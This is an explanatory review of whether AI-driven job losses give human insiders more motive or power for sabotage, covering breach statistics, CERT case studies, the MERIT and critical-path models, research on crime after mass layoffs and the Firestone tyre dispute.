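# AI job losses and insider sabotage: does AI give insiders more motive and more power?

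## What is insider sabotage, and how common is it?

An insider is a person who can harm an organisation because it gave them access, such as an employee, a contractor, a supplier's engineer, or a former employee who still has a working password. Insider sabotage is deliberate harm by an insider to the organisation's systems, data, products or operations. A classic example is a database administrator who deletes the customer records on his last day. Security researchers have collected such cases since the early 2000s, and as AI spreads at work, they also worry that it could give insiders more motive, through job losses, and more power to do harm.

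AI could give insiders more motive for sabotage. Employers now use it to do work that people used to do, and some of those people lose their jobs. Security departments especially fear dismissed employees who have a grievance and still have a login. AI could also make insiders more capable. AI tools write code, explain unfamiliar systems and carry out long sequences of actions, so one person with access may be able to do damage that used to take more skill or time.

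AI could give insiders more motive for sabotage without giving them more power to do damage, or the reverse, and the two claims rest on different evidence. Whether displaced workers turn on their employers is a question of psychology and labour markets. The claim that AI tools multiply the damage is about software, and it applies just as much to saboteurs whose grievances have nothing to do with AI, such as a missed promotion.

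### Who is an insider, and which acts are sabotage

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including its buildings, networks and staff. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has used almost the same words since May 2023. Before then, it defined an insider as someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access. NPSA (2023) gave three reasons for removing malice from the definition: people with access also cause harm by accident, most definitions in the literature it reviewed leave malice out, and the old wording did not distinguish everyone with access from the few who become a threat. That distinction matters for counting, because if "insider" already means wrongdoer, it makes no sense to ask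 what share of insiders do wrong.

Some writers now also apply the word "insider" to AI systems, as Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer do in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Below, "insider" always means a person.

CISA defines sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. Its examples include damaging facilities, contaminating clean rooms, deleting code and refusing to follow maintenance procedures. Other insider offences are similar and hard to distinguish from sabotage.

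Sabotage differs from theft in that the insider wants to deprive the organisation of something, not to have it. An engineer who copies source code for a competitor commits theft, and if he also wipes the company's copy when he leaves, he commits sabotage too. Fraud can also cause damage, as when a payroll clerk corrupts the accounts to hide money she has paid herself, but her aim is to conceal the fraud. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), the US Secret Service and CERT study on which much later work builds, sorted such cases by the insider's primary goal and left out those driven by money or theft, so it would count the clerk's case as fraud.

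Leaking is harder to classify. Suppose a former employee emails a firm's customers their own passwords, purely to humiliate the firm. Under the narrow definition used here, this is leaking, because every system keeps running and the harm comes from disclosure. Keeney and her co-authors would have called it sabotage, because they included attacks on an organisation's reputation in their definition.

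Sabotage and negligence can involve the same act. CISA lists ignoring messages to install security updates as negligence, and lists non-compliance with IT procedures as sabotage when the insider intends harm. An administrator who stops updating the servers could be committing either, and nobody could tell which from the servers alone.

CISA's list does not include industrial action, which needs to be distinguished from sabotage because AI layoffs are labour disputes as well as security problems. Strikers openly stop work together without damaging equipment or systems, and in many countries the law protects them. If engineers change the administrator passwords before they walk out, so that nobody else can run the plant, the walkout is still a strike, but locking the employer out of its own systems is sabotage. An employer that counts every go-slow as sabotage will report a surge in sabotage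 whenever it cuts jobs.

### Four quantities that set the harm

A simple product keeps the motive question and the capability question apart:

**expected harm per year = people with access × chance that one of them attempts sabotage in the year × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage per success**

AI could raise or lower the terms in this estimate. The number of people with access falls when an employer replaces staff, but only if someone closes the leavers' accounts. Any effect of job loss and automation anxiety (the fear of replacement among people still in work) would be on the chance of an attempt. The chance of success rises if a chatbot can supply technical knowledge the insider lacks, and falls if the employer's own AI monitoring catches the insider first. Damage per success grows when an insider can direct an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and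 accounts) across hundreds of machines, or when job cuts leave fewer people with broad access. Better automated backups reduce the damage.

The product has to be calculated separately for each group of staff, because the people whose motive changes may not be the people who can do much harm. A hypothetical firm has 10,000 staff, 100 of them administrators with privileged access, meaning rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as the power to delete data or change other people's accounts. In each group, one person in 10,000 attempts sabotage each year, and half the attempts succeed. A successful attempt costs the firm $50,000 if made by an ordinary user and $5 million if made by an administrator. The expected harm is about $50,000 a year, and the 100 administrators account for half of it.

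If AI layoffs double the attempt rate among ordinary staff only, expected harm rises by about half, to roughly $75,000. If motive stays the same but AI tools let an ordinary user do ten times as much damage, expected harm rises to about $270,000. If both happen, it passes $500,000. The two effects multiply when they fall on the same people, which is why motive and power should be considered together after being considered separately.

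### What the counts of cases measure

The product requires a base rate, which is the share of people with access who commit sabotage in a year. Several organisations publish figures that might appear to provide one.

The largest collection is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, a telecoms company, which pools anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Insiders were involved in 12% of the breaches, down from 18% the year before. Most of those cases were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Verizon's category for intentional abuse of access, "privilege misuse", includes 1,141 incidents and 766 breaches, or 3% to 4% of all breaches. That share was about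 8% in the 2024 edition, and Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in who contributes data.

Even intentional misuse usually isn't meant to cause harm. In 60% of the misuse breaches the motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. The motive was money in 33% and a grudge in 4%. If the 4% share holds for all 766 breaches, grudges motivated about thirty of them in a year of worldwide data.

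The figure of thirty is too low for sabotage because of how Verizon defines its terms. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only when data reached someone unauthorised, and its motive figures cover only breaches, so they leave out an insider who deletes everything but discloses nothing. Verizon also classes former employees as external. The grudge figure therefore excludes a sacked administrator who logs back in and wipes the servers, both because they no longer work there and because no data was disclosed.

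For cases that reached a court, the best source is a database kept by the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, with US Defense Department funding. It is also the closest thing to an official caseload, since neither CISA nor NPSA gives a count of cases with its definitions. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, describe more than 3,000 incidents collected since 2001, each ending in a conviction or a finding of liability. They include sabotage, but also fraud, theft of intellectual property, espionage, workplace violence and unintentional harm. The database is good evidence of how attacks unfold, but it covers only people who got caught, so it is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) includes the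 same warning about the cases behind its own statistics.

Nobody knows how many cases of insider sabotage go unrecorded, but the reasons are well understood. Keeney and colleagues list three: the damage is too small to justify a prosecution, the evidence is too thin, or the company fears the publicity. Sabotage can also be mistaken for an ordinary fault, such as a failure blamed on a server that nobody updated. Even when the law requires companies to notify victims of a breach, they can say little about it. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that tracks breach notices, found that only 24% of the notices issued in the first half of 2026 explained how the breach happened.

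That organisation has also published the figure that bears most directly on AI and layoffs. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports 21 cases of insider wrongdoing in six months, against three in the whole of 2025, and attributes the rise to layoffs in the technology sector and recruitment by hostile states. The sevenfold rise starts from a very small number, the 21 cases are about 1% of the 1,803 compromises recorded, and the announcement does not say how many of them involved someone who had lost a job. The centre's full report, quoted in Digital Transactions (2026), acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The count also covers only compromises of personal data, so it would miss most forms of sabotage. The rise is a reason to look more closely at layoffs, but it does not support a stronger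 conclusion.

### Vendor surveys and the posts on criminal forums

Companies that sell security products publish the most quotable numbers. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which the insider-risk firm DTEX sponsored, drew on interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff in 354 organisations. It attributes 53% of incidents to careless employees, 27% to malicious insiders, and 20% to outsiders using stolen logins. The average organisation had 6.3 malicious incidents in the year, costing about $742,000 each.

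The study can't give a base rate for sabotage, for two reasons. All 354 organisations were included because they had already suffered a material insider event, so the study can't show what share of organisations have one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* also lists sabotage under "malicious" incidents alongside data theft, fraud and unauthorised disclosure, with no separate figure. In addition, the study's totals don't match. The average numbers of careless, malicious and stolen-login incidents add up to 25.4 per organisation, or about 9,000 in all, but the study reports 7,490.

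Vendors put malice and carelessness in one total partly because the official definitions encourage this. NPSA's "insider event" covers both intentional and unintentional acts, and a company has to clean up a data leak either way. Vendors also have a commercial reason, since the same monitoring software watches for both and a bigger total helps sell it. The combined figure may be the right one for a security budget, but more than half of it is irrelevant to whether job loss drives people to sabotage.

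Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums and chat channels, counts messages. According to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*, the company found an average of about 34 unique insider-related posts a day between July 2025 and July 2026, and insiders wrote three quarters of the unique posts in July. The posts include criminals looking for an accomplice and general chatter about insider activity, much of the activity concerns fraud, and one person can post many times, so the figure is not a count of employees turning on their employers. Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* (2026), which covers October, picked out only 15 notable offers and solicitations, eight of them from people selling their access, and its analysts could not verify that the claims were genuine.

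The trend does not suggest a surge either. Flashpoint (2026) reported a monthly average of 1,162 posts for 2025, or about 38 a day. In October 2026 it counted 927 unique posts, about 30 a day. If AI layoffs were pushing large numbers of angry staff onto these forums, the number of posts should be rising, but it has fallen. However, the forums are a market for fraud and stolen access, so they are a poor place to look for people who want to damage a company but have nothing to sell.

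### How wide the range is

None of these sources gives both the number of saboteurs and the number of people who could have been saboteurs, so at most they provide two crude limits on the base rate.

The lower estimate spreads CERT's 3,000 cases over twenty years and an American workforce of very roughly 160 million. That gives about one recorded insider incident of any kind per million workers per year, so recorded sabotage is rarer still. The upper estimate assumes Ponemon's 6.3 malicious incidents happened at an employer with 10,000 staff, which gives about 600 per million. That figure covers every malicious act, in organisations known to have had trouble, and it depends heavily on the assumed headcount. The true rate of sabotage probably lies between the two, so it is uncertain by a factor of several hundred.

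These estimates are so uncertain that AI layoffs could double the rate of sabotage without any of these series showing it, and a change in reporting habits could make the rate appear to double when it hadn't. Testing whether AI job losses increase the motive for sabotage therefore requires studies that compare people who lost their jobs with similar people who kept them, rather than national totals. Because sabotage is rare, employers would also struggle to identify saboteurs in advance. Even at the top of the range, more than 999 of every 1,000 people with access commit no sabotage in a given year, so a screening test of ordinary accuracy would flag mostly innocent staff.

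## What do known saboteurs have in common before they act?

The most detailed evidence on what precedes sabotage comes from 49 American incidents that Keeney and colleagues reconstructed for the US Secret Service and CERT in 2005. The attacks took place between 1996 and 2002, in sectors that the government counted as critical infrastructure, a broad category. About 63% of the organisations were in IT and telecommunications, and 16% were government bodies. Of the 46 whose size the researchers knew, 19 had a hundred employees or fewer.

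The researchers found their cases in news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's computer-fraud investigations. They traced each case back from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea. They used police and court records, news reports, and interviews with people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, but they interviewed only one of the saboteurs. They tried to answer several hundred questions about each case. When the records didn't answer a question, they left that case out of the percentage for it, so the percentages that follow do not all refer to the same 49 people.

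### Grievances, triggers and simple methods

Most of the saboteurs (86%) held technical jobs, usually as system administrators or programmers. Employers had given about 90% of the group administrator rights or other privileged access when they joined. Men made up 96% of the group, but the saboteurs varied in other ways. They were 17 to 60 years old, about half were married, and 30% had an arrest on record. Keeney and her colleagues concluded that malicious insiders have no demographic profile.

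In 92% of the cases, a specific event or series of events set off the attack. The trigger was the end of the insider's employment in 47%, a dispute with a current or former employer in 20%, and a demotion or transfer in 13%. Before the attack, 85% of the insiders held a grievance, nearly always about work, and 84% acted at least partly for revenge.

About 80% of the saboteurs had behaved in ways that worried someone, for example by arriving late, arguing with colleagues or doing their job badly. In 31% of cases someone else, usually a coworker, knew something about the insider's plans or activities. About 20% of the saboteurs threatened harm, nearly always in conversation with a third party, and only one threatened his target directly.

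In one case, coworkers saw warning signs but did not report them. A network manager left work without notice, trained a webcam on the computer room so he could watch his colleagues from home, and showed off office equipment he meant to take. His colleagues thought this was normal for a "weird tech guy", and recent staff changes had made them afraid of losing their own jobs if they complained. After he left, the company stopped payment on his severance cheque. He phoned a former coworker and said he had hidden ways into the network and would use them to take it down. The coworker told no one. The attack shut down the company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days, and the vice president of information services first learned of the phone call during the researchers' conference call about the case.

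In 61% of cases the insider used only simple methods, such as ordinary user commands or a computer someone had left unlocked. In 43% of cases the insider still had authorised access. In another 26% the insider had left but the employer had not closed the account, and in the remaining 31% the insider got in even though the employer had cut off access. One software engineer had logged in from home a few days before his company fired him. The company blocked new connections but left the old one open, and when he got home he used it to delete critical files from the manufacturing system.

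### Very few of the leavers had been through a layoff

About 59% of the saboteurs, or 29 people, had already left their jobs when they attacked. Of them, about 14 (48%) had been fired, 11 (38%) had resigned and two (7%) had been laid off.

One of the two was probably the application developer whose story opens the 2005 study. An IT firm that was downsizing laid him off just before Christmas. Three weeks later he got into its network with a former coworker's username and password and put pornographic images on the company's web pages. He also emailed each customer that the site had been hacked, and included that customer's own login details. An investigation failed to identify him. A month and a half later he returned, reset all the network passwords and changed 4,000 price records to false figures. Investigators traced this attack to him, and a court sentenced him to five months in prison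 and ordered him to pay $48,600.

This case shows that a layoff can lead to sabotage. The 7% figure doesn't show whether layoffs raise or lower the risk, though, because the study doesn't report what share of all leavers were laid off. If layoffs accounted for 7% of departures from comparable jobs in those years, laid-off staff were as likely to attack as the average leaver. If the share was 20%, they were about a third as likely, and if it was 2%, they were more than three times as likely. The 7% is also imprecise, because it comes from two layoffs among 29 leavers. Even if those 29 were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 23%.

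In a companion report from the same project, Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008) studied 52 insider incidents of every kind in IT and telecommunications. Again, 7% of the leavers, or two people, had been laid off. They may well be the same two people, because both reports drew on the same collection of about 150 incidents and most of the sabotage cases came from that sector.

Fired staff are probably over-represented among the saboteurs, at 48%, since in most years more Americans quit than are fired or laid off. That doesn't show that being fired made them attack. Employers fire people partly for the sort of conduct that 80% of these saboteurs had already shown, so the same difficult temperament could explain both the firing and the sabotage. Layoffs usually select people by the job they do, so a company that replaces a department with AI dismisses a more ordinary group of people than the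 ones it fires for misconduct. The record of fired saboteurs may therefore overstate the danger from people replaced by AI.

People who leave voluntarily can also seek revenge. In the project's 2004 report on banking and finance, an employee who had quit over the size of his annual bonus left behind a logic bomb, hidden code that does damage when a set condition is met. It hit more than 1,300 of the company's servers and cost about $3 million to repair.

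The dates of the 49 incidents allow a rough check on whether layoffs lead to more sabotage. Technology companies cut many jobs in 2001 and 2002, after the dot-com crash, so any wave of sabotage caused by mass layoffs should have started to appear in those years. Keeney and colleagues counted six incidents in each, compared with between five and nine a year from 1996 to 2000. These counts show no sign of a wave, but they are too small to rule out an increase, and some attacks from 2002 may not have reached the courts or newspapers by the time the researchers searched.

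### MERIT, a model of how a grievance becomes an attack

CERT built a model called MERIT (Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat) to try to describe the order in which things happened to saboteurs. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) presents the model, which uses system dynamics, a method that represents a problem as a set of feedback loops. The paper illustrates the model with Ian, a fictional system administrator whose story combines features of the real cases.

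The sequence starts with what Moore and colleagues call a personal predisposition. This can be a serious mental health problem (including addiction), poor social skills (such as a habit of bullying colleagues), or a history of breaking rules. In the model, this predisposition explains why one person attacks when coworkers in the same conditions do not. Ian, for example, is arrogant and has a drinking problem.

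Next, if managers are lax, an employee's expectations grow with each concession. Ian joined the company when it was new and has been its only system administrator for four years. He wrote the software the company depends on and assumes he will stay in control of it.

Then the employee loses that freedom or recognition. A new supervisor may start enforcing rules that nobody enforced before, or a bonus may be smaller than expected. Ian's company hires more staff and makes someone else lead administrator. In the model, disgruntlement comes mainly from the gap between what an employee expected and what he got.

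Disgruntlement then shows in behaviour, such as quarrels, absences and worse work. Managers usually respond with a sanction, such as a reprimand, a demotion or reduced access to systems. Sanctions can stop the bad behaviour, but they can also deepen the grievance, which leads to worse behaviour and more sanctions. According to Moore and colleagues, the outcome depends largely on the employee's predisposition.

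An angry employee with technical skills may prepare an attack by creating a secret account, sabotaging the backups or writing a logic bomb. Each hidden way into the system makes his next step harder to see, which can embolden a cautious person. His managers may be making this easier, because managers who trust their staff tend to monitor them less. They then find fewer warning signs, which makes them more trusting. Moore and colleagues call this the trust trap.

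Saboteurs usually attack after they lose their jobs. On the day the company fires him, Ian logs in to a coworker's account with a password the coworker shared with him months earlier and plants a logic bomb. A week later, it deletes all the programs he wrote.

A layoff caused by AI would enter this sequence in the middle. A programmer who loses his job to an AI system has had an expectation broken by an obvious event, but he may not have gone through the years of indulgence, the quarrels or the reprimands. If he decides to attack, his employer may therefore see fewer of the early signs in the model, and the attack could come soon after the layoff.

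In *A Risk Mitigation Model*, a set of conference slides, Cappelli, Moore and Shaw (2006) listed the stressful events in CERT's sabotage cases. Besides the loss of the saboteur's own job, these included the dismissal of other employees and the outsourcing of a project. They also advised managers to consider the effect of layoffs in general. The model therefore allows for someone who keeps his job but commits sabotage in response to colleagues losing theirs. The slides do not give a count of such cases.

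### The critical path

A related model has had more influence on government security departments. Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal in 2015, describes four stages before the hostile act. An employee has personal predispositions, then meets personal, professional or financial stressors, then shows concerning behaviour. Finally, the organisation responds badly by ignoring the behaviour, investigating it poorly or dismissing the employee abruptly. More recent versions, such as CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for current personnel security*, add "crime scripts" that accompany the act itself.

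Shaw and Sellers claim that risk rises as the factors accumulate, which they tend to do in roughly that order. They also say that only a very small proportion of employees ever show all the factors, and that a good response from the organisation can take someone off the path. The theory covers spies, leakers and workplace killers as well as saboteurs, and its worked examples include Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780. The theory isn't independent of MERIT, because Shaw, a psychologist, had helped CERT develop that model.

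The fourth stage is the most useful for an employer planning job cuts, because it is the one the employer controls. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for monitoring senior executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company. When caught, he said he did it because security staff had been rude and angry with him and had humiliated him.

The claim about the first stage, predisposition, matters more to whether AI gives insiders more motive. Shaw and Sellers write, "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." If they are right, a wave of AI layoffs could produce only as many saboteurs as there are predisposed people among those laid off, so laying off even ten thousand well-adjusted administrators would not create a security problem.

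The evidence is too weak to show that all saboteurs have a personal predisposition. The list of predispositions includes anxiety, depression, extreme shyness, past rule-breaking and unusual travel, and an investigator who looked hard enough could find one of these in many innocent people. CERT's figures are also inconsistent. Moore and colleagues report that all the saboteurs in their model's cases showed the influence of a personal predisposition. Slides that Cappelli and colleagues presented two years earlier put the share with a known predisposition at 60% at most and listed the others as unknown. CERT may have learned more about the cases in the meantime, or may have started to apply the idea more loosely.

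In the same article, Shaw and Sellers also write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage attacks on critical infrastructure systems. That figure deserves caution, because the share was far lower in the 2005 study. Employers had fired about 14 of its 49 saboteurs, or 29%, and only 59% had left their jobs for any reason.

### Fraudsters and thieves follow a different pattern

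Grievance is much more common in sabotage than in insider crime in general. The table compares the 49 sabotage cases with the 52 IT and telecommunications cases that Kowalski and colleagues studied. Twenty-two of those 52 cases involved theft, fraud or both, but no sabotage.

| | Sabotage cases, all sectors | All insider cases, IT and telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| A specific event set off the attack | 92% | 73% |
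| Insider held a grievance | 85% | 56% |
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% | 56% |
| Others saw the insider as disgruntled | 57% | 32% |
| Insider had already left | 59% | 47% |

Because the two groups overlap, the true difference between saboteurs and other offenders is probably larger than the table suggests. Cappelli and colleagues drew a sharper contrast. They described the typical fraudster as a current employee in a non-technical job, as likely to be a woman as a man, who acted out of greed and used an ordinary login during working hours. They described the typical saboteur as a man who had left a technical job and attacked remotely in the evening or at the weekend. Fraud also develops slowly. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) studied 80 fraud cases in American financial firms, and the offenders had been in their jobs for more than five years on average before they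 started, according to Help Net Security's *Insider threat in financial services sector*.

Britain's main study also mixes different offences. In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), NPSA's predecessor, published an analysis of about 120 British insider cases. Most of the acts were by people who had joined with no malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later. NPSA's *Personnel Security* still uses this finding to argue that checks at recruitment are not enough. It agrees with the American cases, where the trouble mostly began at work. But sabotage is only one of the five types into which CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most cases of computer misuse, alongside fraud, the removal of sensitive information, illicit lookups and helping outside hackers. The same paper cites a PwC survey in which 6% of 662 respondents reported at least one case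 of sabotage to systems or data, well below the share that reported leaks. Findings about insiders as a whole therefore mainly describe people who wanted money or information, and are a weak guide to people who want to hurt a former employer.

The 2005 American study, however, left out cases driven by money or theft, so revenge was one of the few motives that remained. Revenge was present in 84% of the cases in the study, but the way the researchers chose those cases guaranteed a high figure.

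### What a collection of attacks cannot reveal

In all of this evidence, the researchers studied only people who had attacked, a weakness called selecting on the outcome. The evidence shows how many saboteurs had a grievance, but an employer wants to know how many people with a grievance become saboteurs. To estimate that, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of aggrieved employees who did nothing.

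Of the saboteurs, 85% had a grievance about their work. If 10% of comparable staff who never attacked anything also had one, a grievance would be associated with a roughly fiftyfold increase in the risk of sabotage. If 60% did, which is not absurd for a question as broad as whether someone has a complaint about an employer, supervisor or coworker, the increase would be less than fourfold. The case studies are consistent with either figure. The same problem applies to lateness, arguments and poor performance, which are common in any large office.

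Kowalski and colleagues found that 91% of the insiders in their cases were men, but pointed out that men also held 73% of American computer and mathematical jobs in 2004. Men were still overrepresented, though by much less than the 91% alone suggests. Nobody produced an equivalent figure for how common grievances, disputes, demotions or layoffs were among comparable workers.

Some findings hold up without a formal comparison group because the background rate is roughly known. Technical staff are a small minority of most workforces, so selection alone can't explain why 86% of the saboteurs held technical jobs. The same reasoning applies to privileged access. These findings concern who is able to do serious damage through computers, and they are much more secure than anything the cases show about motive.

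The known cases are probably also skewed toward saboteurs who are easy to catch. In the 2005 study, 90% of the saboteurs faced criminal charges. A recently fired administrator who had threatened the company is an obvious suspect, but a careful employee with no public grievance may never be identified. The laid-off developer escaped detection after his first attack and might have been left out of the study if he had not attacked again. So the known cases probably exaggerate how often saboteurs are angry, vocal and recently fired, though nobody can tell by how much.

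Hindsight may also have distorted the accounts. The researchers interviewed investigators and company representatives after the attacks, when everyone knew who was responsible. People who have just lost a database to a former colleague are likely to remember him as disgruntled and to recall his lateness. The network manager's coworkers thought he was only eccentric at the time.

The models have these problems and one more. *An Experience Using System Dynamics to Facilitate an Insider Threat Workshop*, by Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, explains that the team built MERIT from 30 of the 49 sabotage cases, chosen because their files contained enough information, and then checked it against those same cases. This is an easy test, because a model is likely to fit the cases it was built from. MERIT would be more convincing if it could pick out, from a group of dismissed administrators, the ones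 who later attacked.

In their 2008 report, Moore and colleagues acknowledged that findings from comparing case studies "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to other cases, and that studies following people forward in time would always be difficult because sabotage is so rare. They designed MERIT mainly to train managers, and a plausible story drawn from real attacks is useful for that. Shaw and Sellers say that the science of assessing security risks is in its infancy and that researchers still need to test the order of events on the critical path.

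The case studies give good reason to think that saboteurs usually have a grievance against their employer and that losing a job often triggers the attack. They cannot show whether losing a job makes an otherwise ordinary person more likely to attack, which is what matters when an employer replaces ordinary people with AI.

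## Does losing a job make people more likely to harm their employer?

Case files cannot answer this question because they leave out the people who lost a job and did nothing. The finding that 7% of the saboteurs who had left their jobs had been laid off comes from such files. Economists get better evidence by following large numbers of workers through employment and court records and comparing those who lost their jobs with similar people who kept theirs.

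Simply comparing people who lost their jobs with people who kept them would be misleading, because the conduct that gets people fired, such as fighting or stealing, also gets them into trouble with the police.

Studying mass layoffs avoids much of this problem. When a factory loses its main customer and dismisses a third of its staff, no individual worker's behavior caused the layoffs, and the people dismissed are fairly typical of the workforce. If they then commit more crime than similar workers elsewhere, but did not before the layoffs, job loss is the most likely reason.

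### Crime after mass layoffs

The largest study of this kind is *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, by Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022). They linked the job records of Brazilian men to criminal court cases from 2009 to 2017. They defined a mass layoff as a firm with at least 15 workers dismissing a third or more of them within a year. They matched each dismissed man with one who kept his job that year at a firm with no mass layoff. The two men had the same birth year, pay band and time in the job, and worked in the same industry and state for firms of similar size.

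The dismissed men had a somewhat higher prosecution rate than the comparison group even before they lost their jobs. Britto and colleagues therefore compared how much each group's rate changed, which cancels out any constant gap between them. In the years before the layoffs, the two rates moved in parallel.

In the year before the layoff, courts opened criminal cases against 0.52% of the men who were about to lose their jobs. Over the next four years, their yearly prosecution rate rose by 0.12 percentage points more than the comparison group's, an increase of 23%, or about 12 more men prosecuted each year for every 10,000 who lost their jobs. Crimes with an economic motive, such as theft and drug dealing, rose by 43%, and violent crimes by 17%.

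To check whether the rise came from police watching unemployed men more closely, Britto and colleagues looked only at people caught in the act, because officers have less discretion about whom to pursue in those cases. Such cases rose by 134% after job loss, partly because they include many robberies and drug offences, which job loss affects most.

Britto and colleagues estimate that job loss raised the risk for 98% of the workers, by about 7% for the least affected tenth and 68% for the most affected tenth. Young men and men who had not been in their jobs long were much more likely to be in the most affected tenth. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that young and recently hired workers account for the entire rise.

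Lack of money seems to explain much of the effect. Brazilian workers who had claimed unemployment benefits after an earlier layoff could claim again only if at least 16 months had passed between the two layoffs. Men who just met this minimum were otherwise much like men who just missed it. In the first six months, those who could claim were 21% less likely to be prosecuted, enough to cancel the rise that job loss caused. The difference disappeared when the benefits ran out, after five months at most.

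That result is less certain than the main one. If benefits made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. But Britto and colleagues also followed 3.2 million people whose benefits ran out, and the rate at which police caught them committing crimes rose by 36% immediately afterwards. Men with benefits stayed out of work longer than men without them but committed less crime, so idle time doesn't explain the pattern.

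### Denmark and the United States

*Job Displacement and Crime* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2016) studied Danish men born between 1945 and 1960 who had worked for their employers for years before a mass layoff in the early 1990s. The share who committed a crime rose from 1.33% to 1.85% in the year they lost their jobs, a larger relative rise than in Brazil. The increase was mostly in property crime and lasted up to seven years.

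*The Effects of Job Loss on Crime* (Rose, 2018) uses records of 340,000 people in Washington State who had been in prison or on probation. It compares those who lost their jobs when their firm shrank with coworkers whom the firm kept on at first. Offending rose by 30% to 50% in the quarter of the job loss. Over three years, the people who lost their jobs were 30% more likely to offend at least once.

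| | Brazil | Denmark | Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost their jobs | Men aged 20 to 50 | Men with long service | People with a criminal record |
| Rise in crime | 23%, averaged over four years | 39% in the year of job loss | 30% over three years |
| Largest effects | Robbery and drug offences | Property crime | Property crime and domestic violence |
| Did benefits reduce crime? | Yes, until they ran out | No significant effect | Yes |

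The three teams agree that losing a job makes some people commit crimes, even when the layoff has nothing to do with their conduct, but they disagree about the effect of benefits. *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime* (2018), a later version of the Danish work, found that crime spiked when benefits ended but that benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost earnings. In Washington State, larger benefits reduced offending.

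The prospect of another job also matters. Khanna, Medina and colleagues, in *Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia*, found that mass layoffs in Medellín raised arrests, but by less among workers in booming industries, where new jobs were easier to find.

Most known saboteurs held technical jobs, so the results for educated workers matter most here. In Denmark, Bennett and Ouazad found no rise in crime among men with a university education. Britto and colleagues found that education made no difference in Brazil, but the average man in their study had about ten years of schooling and earned roughly twice the minimum wage, so few of them can have run a company's computer systems. The offenders Rose studied were even less likely to have done such work. Less than a third had a formal job in any given quarter, and he notes that fraud and embezzlement were very rare among them.

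### These studies count every crime, whoever the victim

None of the three teams measured harm to the former employer. Their estimates of the effect of job loss include crimes such as robbery and domestic violence. They would also include a programmer wiping his old employer's servers, if a court charged him, but the totals don't show which crimes targeted a former employer.

Property damage is the crime in the Brazilian records closest to sabotage. When Britto and colleagues included all layoffs, not just mass layoffs, they found that prosecutions for property damage rose by 24% after a layoff and prosecutions for slander by 14%. Neither crime brings in money, which suggests that distress or anger also plays a part. The figures do not show how often the damaged property belonged to the former employer.

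Suppose that job loss raises sabotage by the same 23% as crime in general. The highest estimate of the base rate, which includes every kind of malicious act by insiders, was about 600 incidents per million people per year. At that rate, 10,000 people who lost their jobs would cause about seven incidents a year instead of six. At the lowest estimate, there would be almost no incidents with or without the layoff.

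The effect on sabotage could be smaller than 23% because a layoff normally ends the person's access, and because people short of money have little to gain from deleting a database. It could also be much larger because the employer is the obvious target of the person's anger, whereas a robbery victim had nothing to do with the layoff. The crime studies can't show which of these matters more.

### Defective tyres at Firestone

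Better evidence on harm to an employer comes from a tyre factory. In August 2000, Ford and the tyre maker Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres because the treads could suddenly peel off. US safety regulators linked the tyres they were investigating to 271 deaths. In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas (2002) investigated whether a labour dispute at Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, had contributed to the defects.

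The dispute began in January 1994, when the company demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, 30% lower starting pay, and two fewer weeks of holiday for senior staff. The company had just finished its first profitable year since the Japanese firm Bridgestone bought it in 1988. The union's contract expired in April, and its members worked without one until July, when they went on strike. The company hired replacements at 30% less than the union rate.

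In May 1995 the union gave up and offered to return without a contract. The company kept the replacements and took strikers back only when it had work for them, so replacements and returning strikers worked side by side for months. The union did not get a new contract until December 1996.

Krueger and Mas compared the tyres made at Decatur during the dispute with tyres of the same size made there before and after it, and with tyres from two other plants. One, in North Carolina, had no union. The other, in Quebec, had a shorter strike, but the company hired no replacements there because the law forbade it. The recall and the lawsuits had made public a great deal of data that companies normally keep secret, including compensation claims, complaints to the regulator and Firestone's own engineering tests.

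Tyres made at Decatur from 1994 to 1996 were 9% of the tyres of that size but about half of the failures. Four years after production, they were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as tyres from the other two plants.

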